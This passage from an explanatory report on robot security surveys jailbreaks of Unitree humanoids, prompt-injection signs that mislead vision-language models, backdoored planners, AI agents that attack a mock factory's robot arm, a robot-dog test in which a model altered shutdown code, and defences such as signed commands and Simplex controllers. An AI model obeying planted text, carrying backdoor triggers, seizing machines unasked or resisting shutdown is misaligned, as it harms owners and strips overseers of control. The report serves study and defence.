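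A deceived robot still runs its own software, but that software carries out a bad plan. Once an intruder has seized the software, it no longer matters whether the model would refuse a request. The owner of a deceived robot can take down a misleading sign or restart the conversation, but the owner of a seized robot has to remove whatever the intruder installed.

DARKNAVY, a security research firm based in Singapore and Shanghai, went from deception to seizure on Unitree humanoids. Its researchers presented the work in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. The abstract by Qu, Xu and Xiao, in *Skynet Starter Kit*, describes a chain with three links:

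1. One spoken or typed sentence jailbreaks the AI agent on the robot.
2. The researchers use the jailbroken agent to run their own program with root access.
3. A flaw in Unitree's cloud service extends the attack to robots elsewhere on the internet.

The first step only deceives the robot. The second step seizes control of it, which also requires some part of the robot to let the agent's output run as a program with unrestricted privileges. If the agent could choose only from a fixed list of movements, a jailbreak might make the robot wave at the wrong moment, but it could not replace the robot's software.

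The researchers claim in their abstract that the full chain can reach every internet-connected Unitree robot, but the schedule of the Chaos Computer Club, which runs the congress, mentions only the G1. The narrower claim is safer to rely on. The abstract lists no affected firmware versions and no fix, so owners can't tell from it whether their robots are still exposed.

DARKNAVY also showed a spoken takeover at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai. According to Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, the first humanoid then passed the attack by short-range radio to a second robot that had no network connection, which the team controlled within minutes. The spoken command deceived only the first robot. The attack spread to the second as a worm would, through a radio weakness like the Bluetooth flaws in other Unitree robots. Like Laflamme's test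 on two G1s, the demonstration covered only one step from robot to robot, so it doesn't establish how far an outbreak would go.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes Qu taking over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The light on its head turned from blue to red, it stopped responding to its controller, and on Qu's command it rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the attacker first takes control remotely and then bypasses the official controller to drive the motors directly. Qiao doesn't say whether Qu got in through speech or a network flaw, but the rightful operator is locked out by the second stage in either case.

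For the congress, the team spent two weeks getting past the protection on Unitree's firmware and then altered it. heise online's *39C3* reports that the modified robot punched a test dummy when it heard a codeword. The codeword triggered a backdoor that the researchers had already installed, although to an onlooker it would look as if somebody had talked the robot into violence.

DARKNAVY chose the robots for its demonstrations and published no success rates, but the demonstrations do show that a robot's chatbot can be a security risk. Lin Yipei, a robotics engineer, told Qiao that Unitree often shipped its four-legged robots with remote login and low-level control available, because about 80% of them went to research, education and consumers and these functions make development easier. Car makers usually turn such functions off before they sell a product. If a robot leaves them on, an attacker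 who deceives its AI agent can gain more access.

### Signs in front of the camera

An attacker who uses speech must be within earshot of the robot, but one who uses a sign can put it up in advance. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes CHAI as the first academic study of this kind of prompt injection against robots and vehicles. Burbano and colleagues used one language model to suggest short texts for a sign and tested them on the model they wanted to mislead. They then searched for the colours that worked best. The attacker doesn't touch the robot or its software, but must know the robot's task and have tested texts on the same model.

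The team tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. The figures below show how often each model made the decision the attacker wanted, first without the sign and then with it. For the first three rows, the researchers tested the signs on pictures they had not used to design them.

| Task | Setting | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing | Simulated images | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
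| A drone looks for a particular police car | Simulated images | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| A car chooses its next action in traffic | Street photographs with a sign added digitally | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| A small vehicle faces an obstacle with the sign on it | Real camera, printed sign | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| The same vehicle, with the sign to one side | Real camera, printed sign | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

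The results for the small vehicle come from photographs the team took from its point of view in varied light and positions, and they measure wrong decisions rather than collisions. In a separate simulation, a drone flew the whole approach. It chose the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but landed on the roof strewn with debris in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

Without the sign, InternVL gave the attacker's answer in 33.1% of traffic cases, compared with 51.3% with it. If the cases it got wrong without the sign stayed wrong, the sign changed (51.3 − 33.1) / (100 − 33.1), or about 27%, of the decisions it would otherwise have got right. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives about 82%.

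GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without the sign, but the sign misled it more often. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to its better reading ability. Their explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a robot can become easier to mislead as its model gets better at reading, unless the model also gets better at deciding which texts to trust. The signs worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so people nearby might not understand what the robot had read.

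In one test, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and the risk of a collision but still treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe, so a better camera would not have helped.

Many of these signs give the robot false information rather than orders. The drone's operator has authorised it to land on whichever roof is safe, and a sign on the dangerous roof gives it a false reason to land there. The signed-mission gate that Chepuri and Srivastava tested can refuse a destination that the operator never approved, but here the drone's permission covers both roofs. The trick resembles satellite spoofing, in which the autopilot follows its genuine orders using a false position.

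Burbano and colleagues didn't test a defence, but they explain why two obvious ones are inadequate. Accepting instructions only from known people may suit a household, but an automated car has to respond to signs held up by unfamiliar road workers. Making the model ignore all writing would also stop the car from following those signs. They conclude that the robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its surroundings and mission, which is much harder than checking a signature.

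A second source can sometimes show whether a sign or marking is accurate. A drone could measure the roof with lidar before it lands, which would reveal debris regardless of the sign's wording. Lidar wouldn't help it recognise the right police car, because a false marking on another car doesn't change that car's shape. A registration number supplied by the operator would be a better check.

### A trigger hidden in the planner

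*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that puts a backdoor into a robot's planner during training, whereas a sign has to mislead a model that nobody has tampered with. The team works at Binghamton University in New York State, and the robotics conference IROS accepted the paper for 2026.

Many robots with LLM planners send their requests to a large general model on a central server. An engineer can adapt the model to a particular job, such as kitchen work, by training a small set of extra numbers, called a soft prompt, that goes to the server with every request. The attacker in MuTRAP supplies the training data for the soft prompt or works for the service that trains it, and never touches the central model or the robot's hardware.

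The training data include ordinary requests paired with good plans and some requests that contain a trigger word and are paired with harmful plans. The soft prompt learns to produce both kinds of plan, so a buyer who tests it with ordinary requests sees only the good ones.

Al Nahian and colleagues trained seven language models as planners on 5,000 household examples. When a request contained a trigger word, the planners produced the full harmful plan 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without the trigger, they avoided harmful actions at least 99.4% of the time. The team did not run these written plans on robots.

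The team also ran harmless plans for six tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, using five of the models. For every model, the average success rate was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it. Success on individual tasks changed much more. With Llama-2-7B, it fell from 96.9% to 61.5% for working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% for watching television. Someone with a clean planner for comparison might notice such changes, but a buyer normally has only the one the supplier delivered.

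The hardware test was a single demonstration. A robot arm on a wheeled base received a request to serve an apple, with a trigger word added, and carried out a plan that ended with a toy knife and a toy hand. The demonstration shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but the success rates above don't apply to this test.

A backdoor of this kind works only when someone includes the trigger in a request. If only the owner can speak to the robot, the attacker has to trick the owner into saying the trigger. A trigger that also occurs in normal speech would make this trick unnecessary, but it would make the robot misbehave at random and might expose the backdoor.

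Accidental activation was in fact a serious problem for simpler backdoors. When the team chose ten triggers by older methods, unrelated words set off a harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time. Their own method for choosing triggers cut this to 2.5%. Even that may give a buyer a chance. If each of 100 unfamiliar words independently had a 2.5% chance of setting off the backdoor, the probability of seeing at least one harmful plan would be

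1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92%

The buyer would have to run this test away from any real robot. It would be less useful against a backdoor with fewer false activations. Al Nahian and colleagues leave testing defences to later work.

### What it costs to check every plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, presents a defence that doesn't need to find the trigger. A second language model checks the robot's plan before the robot carries it out. This can work whether a jailbreak, a backdoor or a simple mistake produced the plan, as long as nobody has tampered with the second model too.

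Harm can be hard to see in a long plan because each step may look innocent. In one example, a robot puts medicine in a box, does other chores, and later throws the box away. To catch this, PROTEA first removes objects unrelated to the plan. It then examines the actions one at a time, using a language model to update a record of where everything is after each one. When it gets to the step where the robot throws the box away, the record should show that the medicine is inside.

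To test this, the team took 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome and made harmful versions by inserting 91 kinds of bad behaviour. In the harder cases, five or more innocent steps separated the harmful ones. Three of the six judges they tried did well without PROTEA, by reading the whole plan at once:

| Judge | Harmful plans caught: whole plan | Harmful plans caught: PROTEA | Alarms that were correct: whole plan | Alarms that were correct: PROTEA |
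|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

With these judges, PROTEA caught almost no additional harmful plans and stopped many more harmless ones. For every 100 harmful plans that Grok-3-mini caught, it wrongly stopped about 8 harmless ones when it read the whole plan and about 45 with PROTEA. If the test had contained equal numbers of harmless and harmful plans, Grok-3-mini would have stopped roughly 7% of the harmless plans when it read them whole and 43% with PROTEA. At those rates, a household robot with 20 harmless chores a day would refuse one or two of them without PROTEA and eight or nine with it.

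The mistakes came from looking at each step too closely. The judges flagged the robot for walking towards a bin, turning on a second light or throwing away clean towels. Some of these actions were wasteful, but none was an attack. An owner who has to overrule the robot several times a day may well switch the judge off.

PROTEA was more useful for weaker judges. When the models read the whole plan, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of the harmful plans, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%. Removing irrelevant objects raised the detection rate by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and checking step by step raised it further. The researchers recommend choosing the method to suit the judge. These figures come from simulated household plans. On hardware, the team showed only that a robot could carry out one of the harmful plans, by throwing away a container of medicine.

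A plan judge also has little basis for rejecting a plan when the deception concerns a fact. "Land on the left roof" is a good plan if the left roof is clear. If the judge relies on the same camera image as the planner, the sign may mislead both.

Makers could instead program the robot to stop whenever something seems wrong, but then a bystander could halt it by shouting a false warning. If it ignored strangers' warnings, it would also ignore real ones. For a delivery robot on the pavement, stopping needlessly is usually a less serious mistake than ignoring a real warning, but this isn't true when the robot is halfway across a road.

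The judges found lost belongings the hardest harm to detect. Putting paper on a lit stove is dangerous in any home, but putting a phone in the bin may be sabotage or may be the owner's way of getting rid of a broken phone. The plan looks the same in both cases, so the robot has to ask the owner through a channel that a person who gave a bad instruction can't use to reply.

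## AI systems that take control of robots

The strangers who mislead robots with signs are people, and so are the researchers who broke into Unitree's robots and the owner who reached 7,000 Romos. In *I, Robot*, an AI takes the robots for reasons of its own. How close reality has come to this depends on what one means by an AI taking a robot. An AI agent might:

- take control of a robot because somebody told it to
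- take control of a robot without anybody asking it to
- keep control of a robot when the people with authority over it want it back

In the film *I, Robot*, the AI VIKI takes control of the NS-5 robots without being told to and keeps control against their owners' wishes. An agent instructed to take over a robot needs only the skill to break into it, and most of the blame falls on whoever gave the instruction. An agent that acts without being told to must also go beyond its instructions. It may not need to break in to keep control of a robot, because some robots already use an AI model as their planner.

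### The robotic arm in a mock factory

In October 2026 the American government contractor Booz Allen reported a test in which AI models took over factory equipment, including a robotic arm. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the test, which used a mock factory in the company's laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, with no connection to a real plant. "OT" is operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The mock factory had hundreds of devices, including real industrial controllers, sensors, a motor drive and the arm. Booz Allen divided them into zones, as working factories do, so that someone who broke into an office computer couldn't immediately reach the machinery.

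The staff gave the models only the ranges of network addresses, without design documents, program code or guidance on industrial equipment. The models had to identify each device, match it to known weaknesses, write programs to exploit them and move from zone to zone. The models met all eight goals that Booz Allen had set. In the last test, a model found the arm, gained administrative control of it and moved it.

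In one run, a model needed just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, gives the same figure. It covers the route to the control zone, so it isn't the time the arm took to fall. Even so, it leaves a factory's staff very little time. Suppose an alarm sounds at the moment of the breach, and the staff need an hour on average to find the intruder and cut it off, with the actual time varying at random. Their chance of doing so within 16 minutes would be

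1 − e^(−16/60) ≈ 23%

The test required the models to pause for a person's approval before any physical action, so the arm never moved without permission. Someone who wanted to damage a factory would leave out that requirement.

Most of the models' methods were ordinary. They used the devices' own command formats and the default passwords that manufacturers set before sale, which offer little protection because anyone who has read the manual can log in. Pogorelec notes that a skilled engineer could have done the same, but that the work used to take several specialists and days of effort.

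The models also found things nobody had pointed out to them. One found a protective relay, a device that cuts the power when it detects an electrical fault, that kept trying to connect to another device that never responded. The model recognised that the relay mattered for safety and worked out how to impersonate the missing device. Under the right conditions, this could have given it control of the relay.

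In another test, a model took over the screens in the control room. It first altered the wrong copy of the screen software, and when the displays didn't change, it searched for the right one. It also found a gateway that already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. From there it could have sent the controllers real commands while showing the staff false readings. Unlike Ueda and Kwon's mirrored route, this deception doesn't depend on how the machine moves, because the screens can show anything.

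Some of the factory's defences helped, though the models often found ways around them. Firewalls and the separation between zones slowed the models, and monitoring software flagged some of their activity. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting on the equipment blocked an attempt to start a motor remotely.

Reaching eight out of eight goals doesn't show how reliably a model would reach each one. Booz Allen chose the factory's equipment and its weaknesses, and a plant that had changed its default passwords would presumably have taken longer to compromise.

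Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises security services for industrial equipment and uses the Chantilly laboratory as a selling point. In August the company published *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which tested 18 American and Chinese language models as attackers. In September it issued a news release that warned about AI attackers, announced the launch of a product to defend against them, and reported that its own countermeasures had cut such attackers' success by more than 95%. An outside team should repeat the factory test before anyone relies on the exact figures. The main result is still believable because it depends on weaknesses that specialists have known about for years.

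A real attack also provides some evidence. Pogorelec describes an intrusion into the networks of several Mexican government organisations, which the industrial security company Dragos reported in May 2026. The attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude, and the AI identified a management system in the water sector as a possible route to industrial equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached that equipment. It concluded, much as Booz Allen did, that the AI invented no new attack but reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed.

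### A lawnmower fleet and an agent that knew only the product's name

The 38 flaws that IOActive described in a lawnmower, a window cleaner and an exoskeleton came from a joint study with Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) used CAI, an open-source AI agent for security testing, and gave it each product's name but no technical documents. CAI looked for each robot's network and radio connections, tested them for weaknesses and, where it could, wrote programs to confirm any it found.

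The researchers describe CAI as having found the flaws autonomously, but people guided each assessment and stepped in for safety reasons when a test reached a manufacturer's own servers. The study is therefore stronger evidence of what a person and an agent can do together than of what the agent could do alone.

The lawnmower was the Hookii Neomow, and an attack on it could reach far beyond one garden. CAI found nine flaws, three of which combined to expose the fleet:

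- The mower had a maintenance connection that gave root access to anyone on the same network, without authentication.
- The mower stored credentials for Hookii's message server, and they were the same on every mower.
- The server still accepted its default administrator login.

CAI counted 267 connected mowers through the server and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The researchers don't report driving a stranger's mower, so the 267 don't count as hijacked. This is the same kind of failure as Shark's, but more dangerous because a lawnmower has blades.

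The server also showed that an outside device had stayed connected for 49 days and downloaded about 725 megabytes. The researchers don't identify its owner, who could have been an intruder, another researcher or somebody with a legitimate reason to connect.

The window cleaner carried out commands from any Bluetooth device in range without authentication, and it accepted the same command repeatedly because it had no freshness check. An outsider might be able to turn off the suction that holds it to the glass. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported all the flaws to the manufacturers before publication and withheld the details of the attacks until patches were available.

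The total of 38 includes a few weaker findings. Two of the exoskeleton's 12 flaws come from reading its program code, and the team had no working attack for either. One of the window cleaner's 17 was a data leak that CAI detected once and could not reproduce. The severity ratings are also the team's own.

CAI took about seven hours to test the three products. The researchers estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours, which makes CAI nearly five times as fast overall and three to five times as fast on each product. They warn that the durations are approximate and "do not represent controlled measurements". In the only human assessment they report, an outside team spent about five hours on the exoskeleton and got similar results, whereas the estimate for experts averages 11 hours a product. The estimate may therefore overstate CAI's advantage, although the exoskeleton may have been quicker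 to test than the other two products.

The researchers also write that finding these flaws would once have taken months, which is hard to reconcile with 33 hours of expert work, even with several specialists involved. Alias Robotics develops both CAI and a defensive product for robots, so it gains if readers believe the larger figure. Even measured against 33 hours, the time saved is impressive, because an attacker who can test a product in an afternoon has time to try many more, including obscure ones that no specialist would have spent a week on.

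### The small robot that led twelve others away

In a video that Deccan Herald dates to 26 August 2024, a small robot called Erbai enters a Shanghai showroom at night and asks a larger robot whether it is working overtime. The larger robot replies that it never gets off work and has no home, and Erbai invites it to come home with it. According to Gulf News' *Caught on video*, two robots follow at first, and the others join after Erbai gives the command "Go home". Twelve robots follow it in all. The video spread widely that November, and many viewers took it for a hoax.

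The companies on both sides confirmed that the video was real, but the reports disagree about nearly everything else, including who made Erbai. Feng, in *Video of a robot leading a mass escape stokes laughs and fears*, names a start-up called Hangzhou Erbai Intelligent Technology. Gulf News names Unitree, and Deccan Herald mentions only a manufacturer in Hangzhou. Feng's version is more likely, because the start-up has the same name as the robot and a journalist could easily have filled in Unitree by mistake, as it is the best-known robot company in Hangzhou.

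The reports agree that Erbai was acting on someone's instructions. According to Deccan Herald, Erbai's maker said that the scene was a test and that Erbai had orders to persuade the other robots to follow it. Gulf News adds that the maker had asked the Shanghai company beforehand whether Erbai could abduct its robots, and that the company agreed. Both companies denied scripting the scene.

It is less clear how Erbai got the robots to move. The Shanghai company acknowledged that Erbai had accessed its robots' internal operating protocol (the set of commands they obey) and the associated permissions. According to the Kashmir Monitor's *Tiny robot kidnaps 12 bigger bots in Chinese showroom*, which draws partly on the British tabloid The Sun, a spokesperson for the Hangzhou company said Erbai exploited a security loophole.

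In late November 2024, King of Computer Media's *China's AI robot "Er Bai" actually led a great escape* reported that the twelve robots were of various types. The video's creator said that the Shanghai company had cooperated and that Erbai's access to the protocol was part of the arrangement. Gulf News reported that the robots left one by one, but the creator said they never got out of the building because the showroom's main door wasn't connected to the network.

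Erbai probably moved the robots through its access to their operating protocol rather than through the conversation. A spoken invitation can't make a robot walk unless its software turns speech into movement. If the robots had obeyed anyone who spoke to them, Erbai wouldn't have needed the protocol, yet almost every account mentions it. With the protocol, Erbai could have sent the same command without speaking. To settle the question, the companies would have had to repeat the test once with the access but no conversation, and once with the conversation but no access. No report mentions such a trial.

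How much Erbai decided for itself is also uncertain. Its makers sell it as a companion and educational toy. It can hold a conversation, but a person can also operate it by remote control. The companies say the conversation happened in real time, but a person could still have chosen some of the words or commands.

If the Shanghai company gave Erbai the permissions, Erbai had authority over the robots that evening and didn't hijack them. If Erbai used a loophole in a test that the robots' owner had agreed to, the event resembles Booz Allen's. Either way, Erbai acted on a person's instructions. The video shows that the Shanghai robots would accept commands from another company's machine, but gives no evidence that any of them wanted to leave work.

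### Robots taken unasked, and robots not given back

There is no publicly documented case of an AI agent taking over a robot without being told to. AI agents broke into computer systems unasked in 2026, as Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, but those systems were not robots.

The absence of robots from such incidents is only mildly reassuring. The factory test shows that models have the skill, and the break-ins show that agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. Agents with purely digital tasks may simply have had little reason to use robots. But suppose an agent that runs a warehouse has to load a lorry by six o'clock, finds that the robots in the warehouse next door also accept its commands, and uses two of them. Without any of VIKI's ambitions, it would have hijacked the robots to serve its user.

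There is no sharp line between an agent acting on instructions and acting unasked. Booz Allen's staff told the models which goals to reach but not that there was a relay in the factory, so the models chose many of their own targets. The more broadly a person describes a goal, the more of these choices the agent makes. It is more useful to ask whether anyone with authority over a machine had agreed to let the agent take control of it.

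In an experiment, an AI model kept a robot running against a person's wishes, although it hadn't seized the robot first. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room. When the model saw someone press the dog's shutdown button, it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for example by altering the code responsible for it. It did so in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance rarer in the simulation but didn't eliminate it.

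Ten trials are too few to show whether the real dog behaved differently from the simulated one. The button also worked through software that the model could change, unlike a switch that cuts the power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) urges caution about the broader evidence, which comes from tests without robots. In the leading study, a request to comply reduced shutdown avoidance to 0% in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% in its o3, but only to 72% in xAI's Grok 4. Most results for the other twelve models could be evidence against widespread resistance. The paper accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but questions whether this supports predictions of catastrophe.

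A person who sends an AI agent to seize a robot controls the robot only through the agent. If the agent then refused to stop or give the robot up, neither that person nor the owner would have control. Tests so far have shown these behaviors only separately. Booz Allen's models took control of a robot arm but waited for permission to move it, while Palisade's model resisted shutdown on a robot that the researchers had given it.

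### Finding the flaws before an attacker does

Defenders can use the same tools. A manufacturer can run an agent like CAI on its own robot before selling it, with the design documents and source code that an outsider lacks. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a trial of this idea in which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Claude made this work much faster. The researchers wanted to find weaknesses so that the operators of real plants could fix them before an attack. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has an interest in showing that the model helps defenders.

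*Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Somma, Großpointner and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that tests the security of robots and keeps records that let a person follow and supervise the work. The agents completed a security exercise based on ROS, a widely used family of robot software, in all five runs. Five runs of one exercise can't establish reliability, because a system that succeeds 55% of the time would complete all five about one time in twenty.

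Whether a tool that both sides own favours the attacker depends on who uses it first and how often. Suppose a new robot has 12 flaws, and one run of a testing agent finds each of them with a probability of 80%. The manufacturer runs the agent once and repairs what it finds, which leaves 2.4 flaws on average. An attacker then runs the same agent on the finished product. If the runs are independent, the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw is

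1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.8)¹² ≈ 88%

If the manufacturer runs the agent three times before the sale, each flaw has only a 0.2³ = 0.008 chance of surviving, and the attacker's chance falls to

1 − (1 − 0.008 × 0.8)¹² ≈ 7%

Real runs aren't fully independent, because an agent will miss some kinds of flaw every time. An attacker with the same agent would miss them too, but one who waited a year for a better agent might find them. Robots stay in use for many years, so the manufacturer would have to keep testing old robot models with new agents.

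The calculation also assumes that manufacturers repair every flaw they learn about, and many don't. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think the public catalogue of vulnerabilities does little to get products repaired, so they didn't apply for entries for any of their 38 flaws, and owners can't look them up there. Factories can also check without an AI whether they have changed their default passwords. For weaknesses like that, a faster search helps the attacker more than the defender, who could already find them but hadn't acted.

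Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues propose defensive agents that would find flaws in robots already in use and repair them, by replacing shared credentials or closing an open maintenance connection. Repairs would then not have to wait for a slow manufacturer. But such an agent would need deep access to every robot in the fleet, and an intruder who took over the agent would get the same access.

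## Keeping control and getting it back

Several defences can stop a forged command before it reaches the robot's motors, whether a person or an AI agent sent it. They are the robot's keys, the signature and time on the message, the list of permissions, and checks on the software. If they all fail, simpler mechanisms can still limit the harm.

### Keys, signatures and times

Giving each robot its own key prevents a repeat of UniPwn, but the type of key also matters. In the simpler scheme, the operator's station and the robot share a secret number. The station calculates a short code from the command and the secret, and the robot repeats the calculation to check that nobody has altered the command. But anyone who extracts the secret can also produce valid codes. In a public-key scheme, the station signs commands with a private key that never leaves it. The robot stores only the matching public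 key, which can check signatures but can't make them. A thief who captures a delivery robot therefore can't use its key to command the others.

A signature doesn't show when the operator sent a command. The station can include the time, and the robot can reject anything more than half a second old. At 1.5 metres a second, a robot travels 0.75 metres in that time, so a much longer limit would be risky for steering. An attacker could still repeat a message within the half second, so each message also needs a single-use number. These numbers also help if the robot sets its clock from satellite signals. A spoofer could turn the clock back to make an old command look current, but the robot could still reject a number it had already received.

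### SROS2 and permissions that stayed valid

ROS 2, the current generation of the ROS robot software, divides a robot's software into small programs that exchange messages on named topics, such as wheel speed or camera images. By default, any program that can reach the network may join. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, present a set of tools for closing this gap:

1. The owner creates a master key, which signs a certificate of identity for each program or group of programs.
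2. Before two programs communicate, each proves that it holds the private key belonging to its certificate.
3. A signed permission file lists the topics on which each program may send or receive.
4. The programs encrypt their messages, which according to *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) also prevents replay.

Together these provide the authentication, authorisation and freshness checks of the acceptance rule. A tool can draft the permission files by observing which topics each program uses, but it records only a single moment and can miss brief requests. The owner therefore has to run the robot again, see what SROS2 blocks and add the missing permissions.

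Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, searched a mathematical model of the system for states that broke its security requirements. They assumed that one robot in a team was hostile but had genuine credentials, and found four weaknesses:

- Old permission files remained valid, so the robot could keep a copy and present it instead of the new one.
- New permissions took effect only when a program restarted, and the robot could avoid restarting it.
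- A default setting signed some messages without encrypting them, which revealed who was communicating with whom.
- Permission files in official example projects contained readable details about other robots.

In a simulated airport, a hostile cleaning robot kept its permissions for each area after finishing there. Eventually it could close doors throughout the terminal and block the other robots. On a simulated campus, a hostile robot reported false positions for another robot, and the central planner then steered that robot into obstacles. Tests with three real robots produced similar failures.

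In both simulations, the system kept accepting the robot's messages after the owner had withdrawn its authority. The maintainers of ROS 2 acknowledged the findings and published instructions for revoking certificates by hand, but there was no complete automatic fix when Deng and colleagues wrote. Manual revocation may be fast enough for a laboratory, but not for an airport where permissions change with every task. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) reports further ways to break the separation between parties that share a system.

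SROS2 keeps out machines that have no keys. In *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems*, Sakib, Martinez and colleagues (2025) used a small self-driving car, and an attacker's machine on the same network couldn't even list the protected topics. With stolen keys, the car accepted the attacker's machine as genuine, and the attacker could make the car brake, accelerate or miss a stop sign. A tampered copy of the security tools had leaked the keys. The paper also cites studies in which developers often switched the protection off because it slowed messages down.

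A correctly signed message can also be false. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that SROS2 protects messages once they enter the system, but doesn't check whether they match the robot's physical state. A spoofed satellite position would therefore reach the planner with a valid signature.

### Checking the software before it runs

A robot with signed updates installs new software only if it is signed with the maker's key. This check would have stopped the window-cleaning robot that IOActive tested from accepting anyone's firmware. The robot should also refuse older versions, because an intruder could otherwise install a genuine release with a known flaw, but then the owner can't go back to an old version when a new one works badly.

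The signature on an update doesn't reveal changes made after installation, so a start-up check looks for them. A small program in permanent memory verifies the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on. DiLuoffo, Michalson and Sunar (2019), in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy*, warn that the security layer under ROS 2 assumes the operating system is sound and doesn't keep checking it. A start-up check supports that assumption only at start-up, so an intruder who gains root access an hour later can stay until the next restart.

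### Stops and limits outside the main computer

About half of the published robot flaws have no confirmed fix, so owners need protection that works even after an intruder has reached the main computer. Husarion's *EMU Configuration* describes a wheeled robot with a separate unit that monitors regular signals from the main computer. If the signals stop, the unit stops the motors and keeps the emergency stop on. This protects against a crashed computer, but not against an intruder who keeps the signals going while driving the robot at somebody.

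To be sure of stopping a hijacked robot, a person needs a switch that cuts motor power whatever the computer does. Boston Dynamics' Spot has a stop button at the back of its body, according to DroneDeploy's *E-Stop*, but a person has to get close to the moving robot to press it.

Cutting the power is also less safe for a legged robot than for a wheeled one. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* warns that Spot drops if its motors lose power abruptly, and recommends having the robot stop and sit down first. But sitting down requires working software, so an intruder with root access might be able to prevent it. A humanoid has farther to fall and may land on someone. The engineering association IEEE (2025) notes that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when still. The international standards body ISO lists a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots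 as a committee draft.

Limits on speed and force reduce the harm when nobody reaches the stop button. The 2025 industrial robot standard limits the pressure and force of contact with people. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, the standard distinguishes a trapped body part from one that the robot pushes aside. A moving robot's kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed, so slowing it from 3 metres a second to 1 cuts that energy to a ninth. A speed limit restrains an intruder only if it is enforced by motor electronics that the main computer can't reprogram.

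### A simple controller that takes over before a collision

The Simplex design switches controllers automatically, so nobody has to press a button in time. A capable but untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the robot while a simple, trusted controller stands by. A monitor gives control to the trusted one before the robot reaches a state from which the trusted one could no longer bring it to safety.

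*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. A computer can safely use a fast sorting program that nobody has proved correct if a checker confirms the result and a slow, proven program takes over when the check fails. With a moving machine, it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct, so the monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still recover the machine afterwards, which is easier. The Boeing 777 airliner uses the same idea. Its complex normal controller should stay within limits that a simpler one, based on the older 747's, can handle.

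The monitor doesn't have to work out whether an intruder, a misleading sign or a programming error produced the command. Nor does it have to understand a plan, as a judge such as PROTEA does. To prevent collisions, it only needs to compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the robot needs to stop. For a robot with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking rate *a*,

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

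At 1.5 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, this is

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.3 + 0.56 = 0.86 metres

The trusted controller must therefore act before an obstacle is nearer than 0.86 metres. The figure changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Change from the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.86 m |
| The untrusted controller speeds up at 2 m/s² during the reaction time | 1.24 m |
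| A slippery floor halves the braking | 1.43 m |
| A person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s | 2.29 m |
| The robot moves at 3 m/s | 2.85 m |

A designer who is worried about hijacking should allow for the sudden acceleration, because an intruder may choose exactly that moment to speed up.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built the design into a small rover. They divided its onboard computer into two isolated parts. The trusted part had the lidar and motors but no internet access, while the other had the neural network, the camera and an internet connection. As obstacles got closer, the trusted part limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second, then to 1, and then stopped the rover, which stayed still until a person acknowledged the stop.

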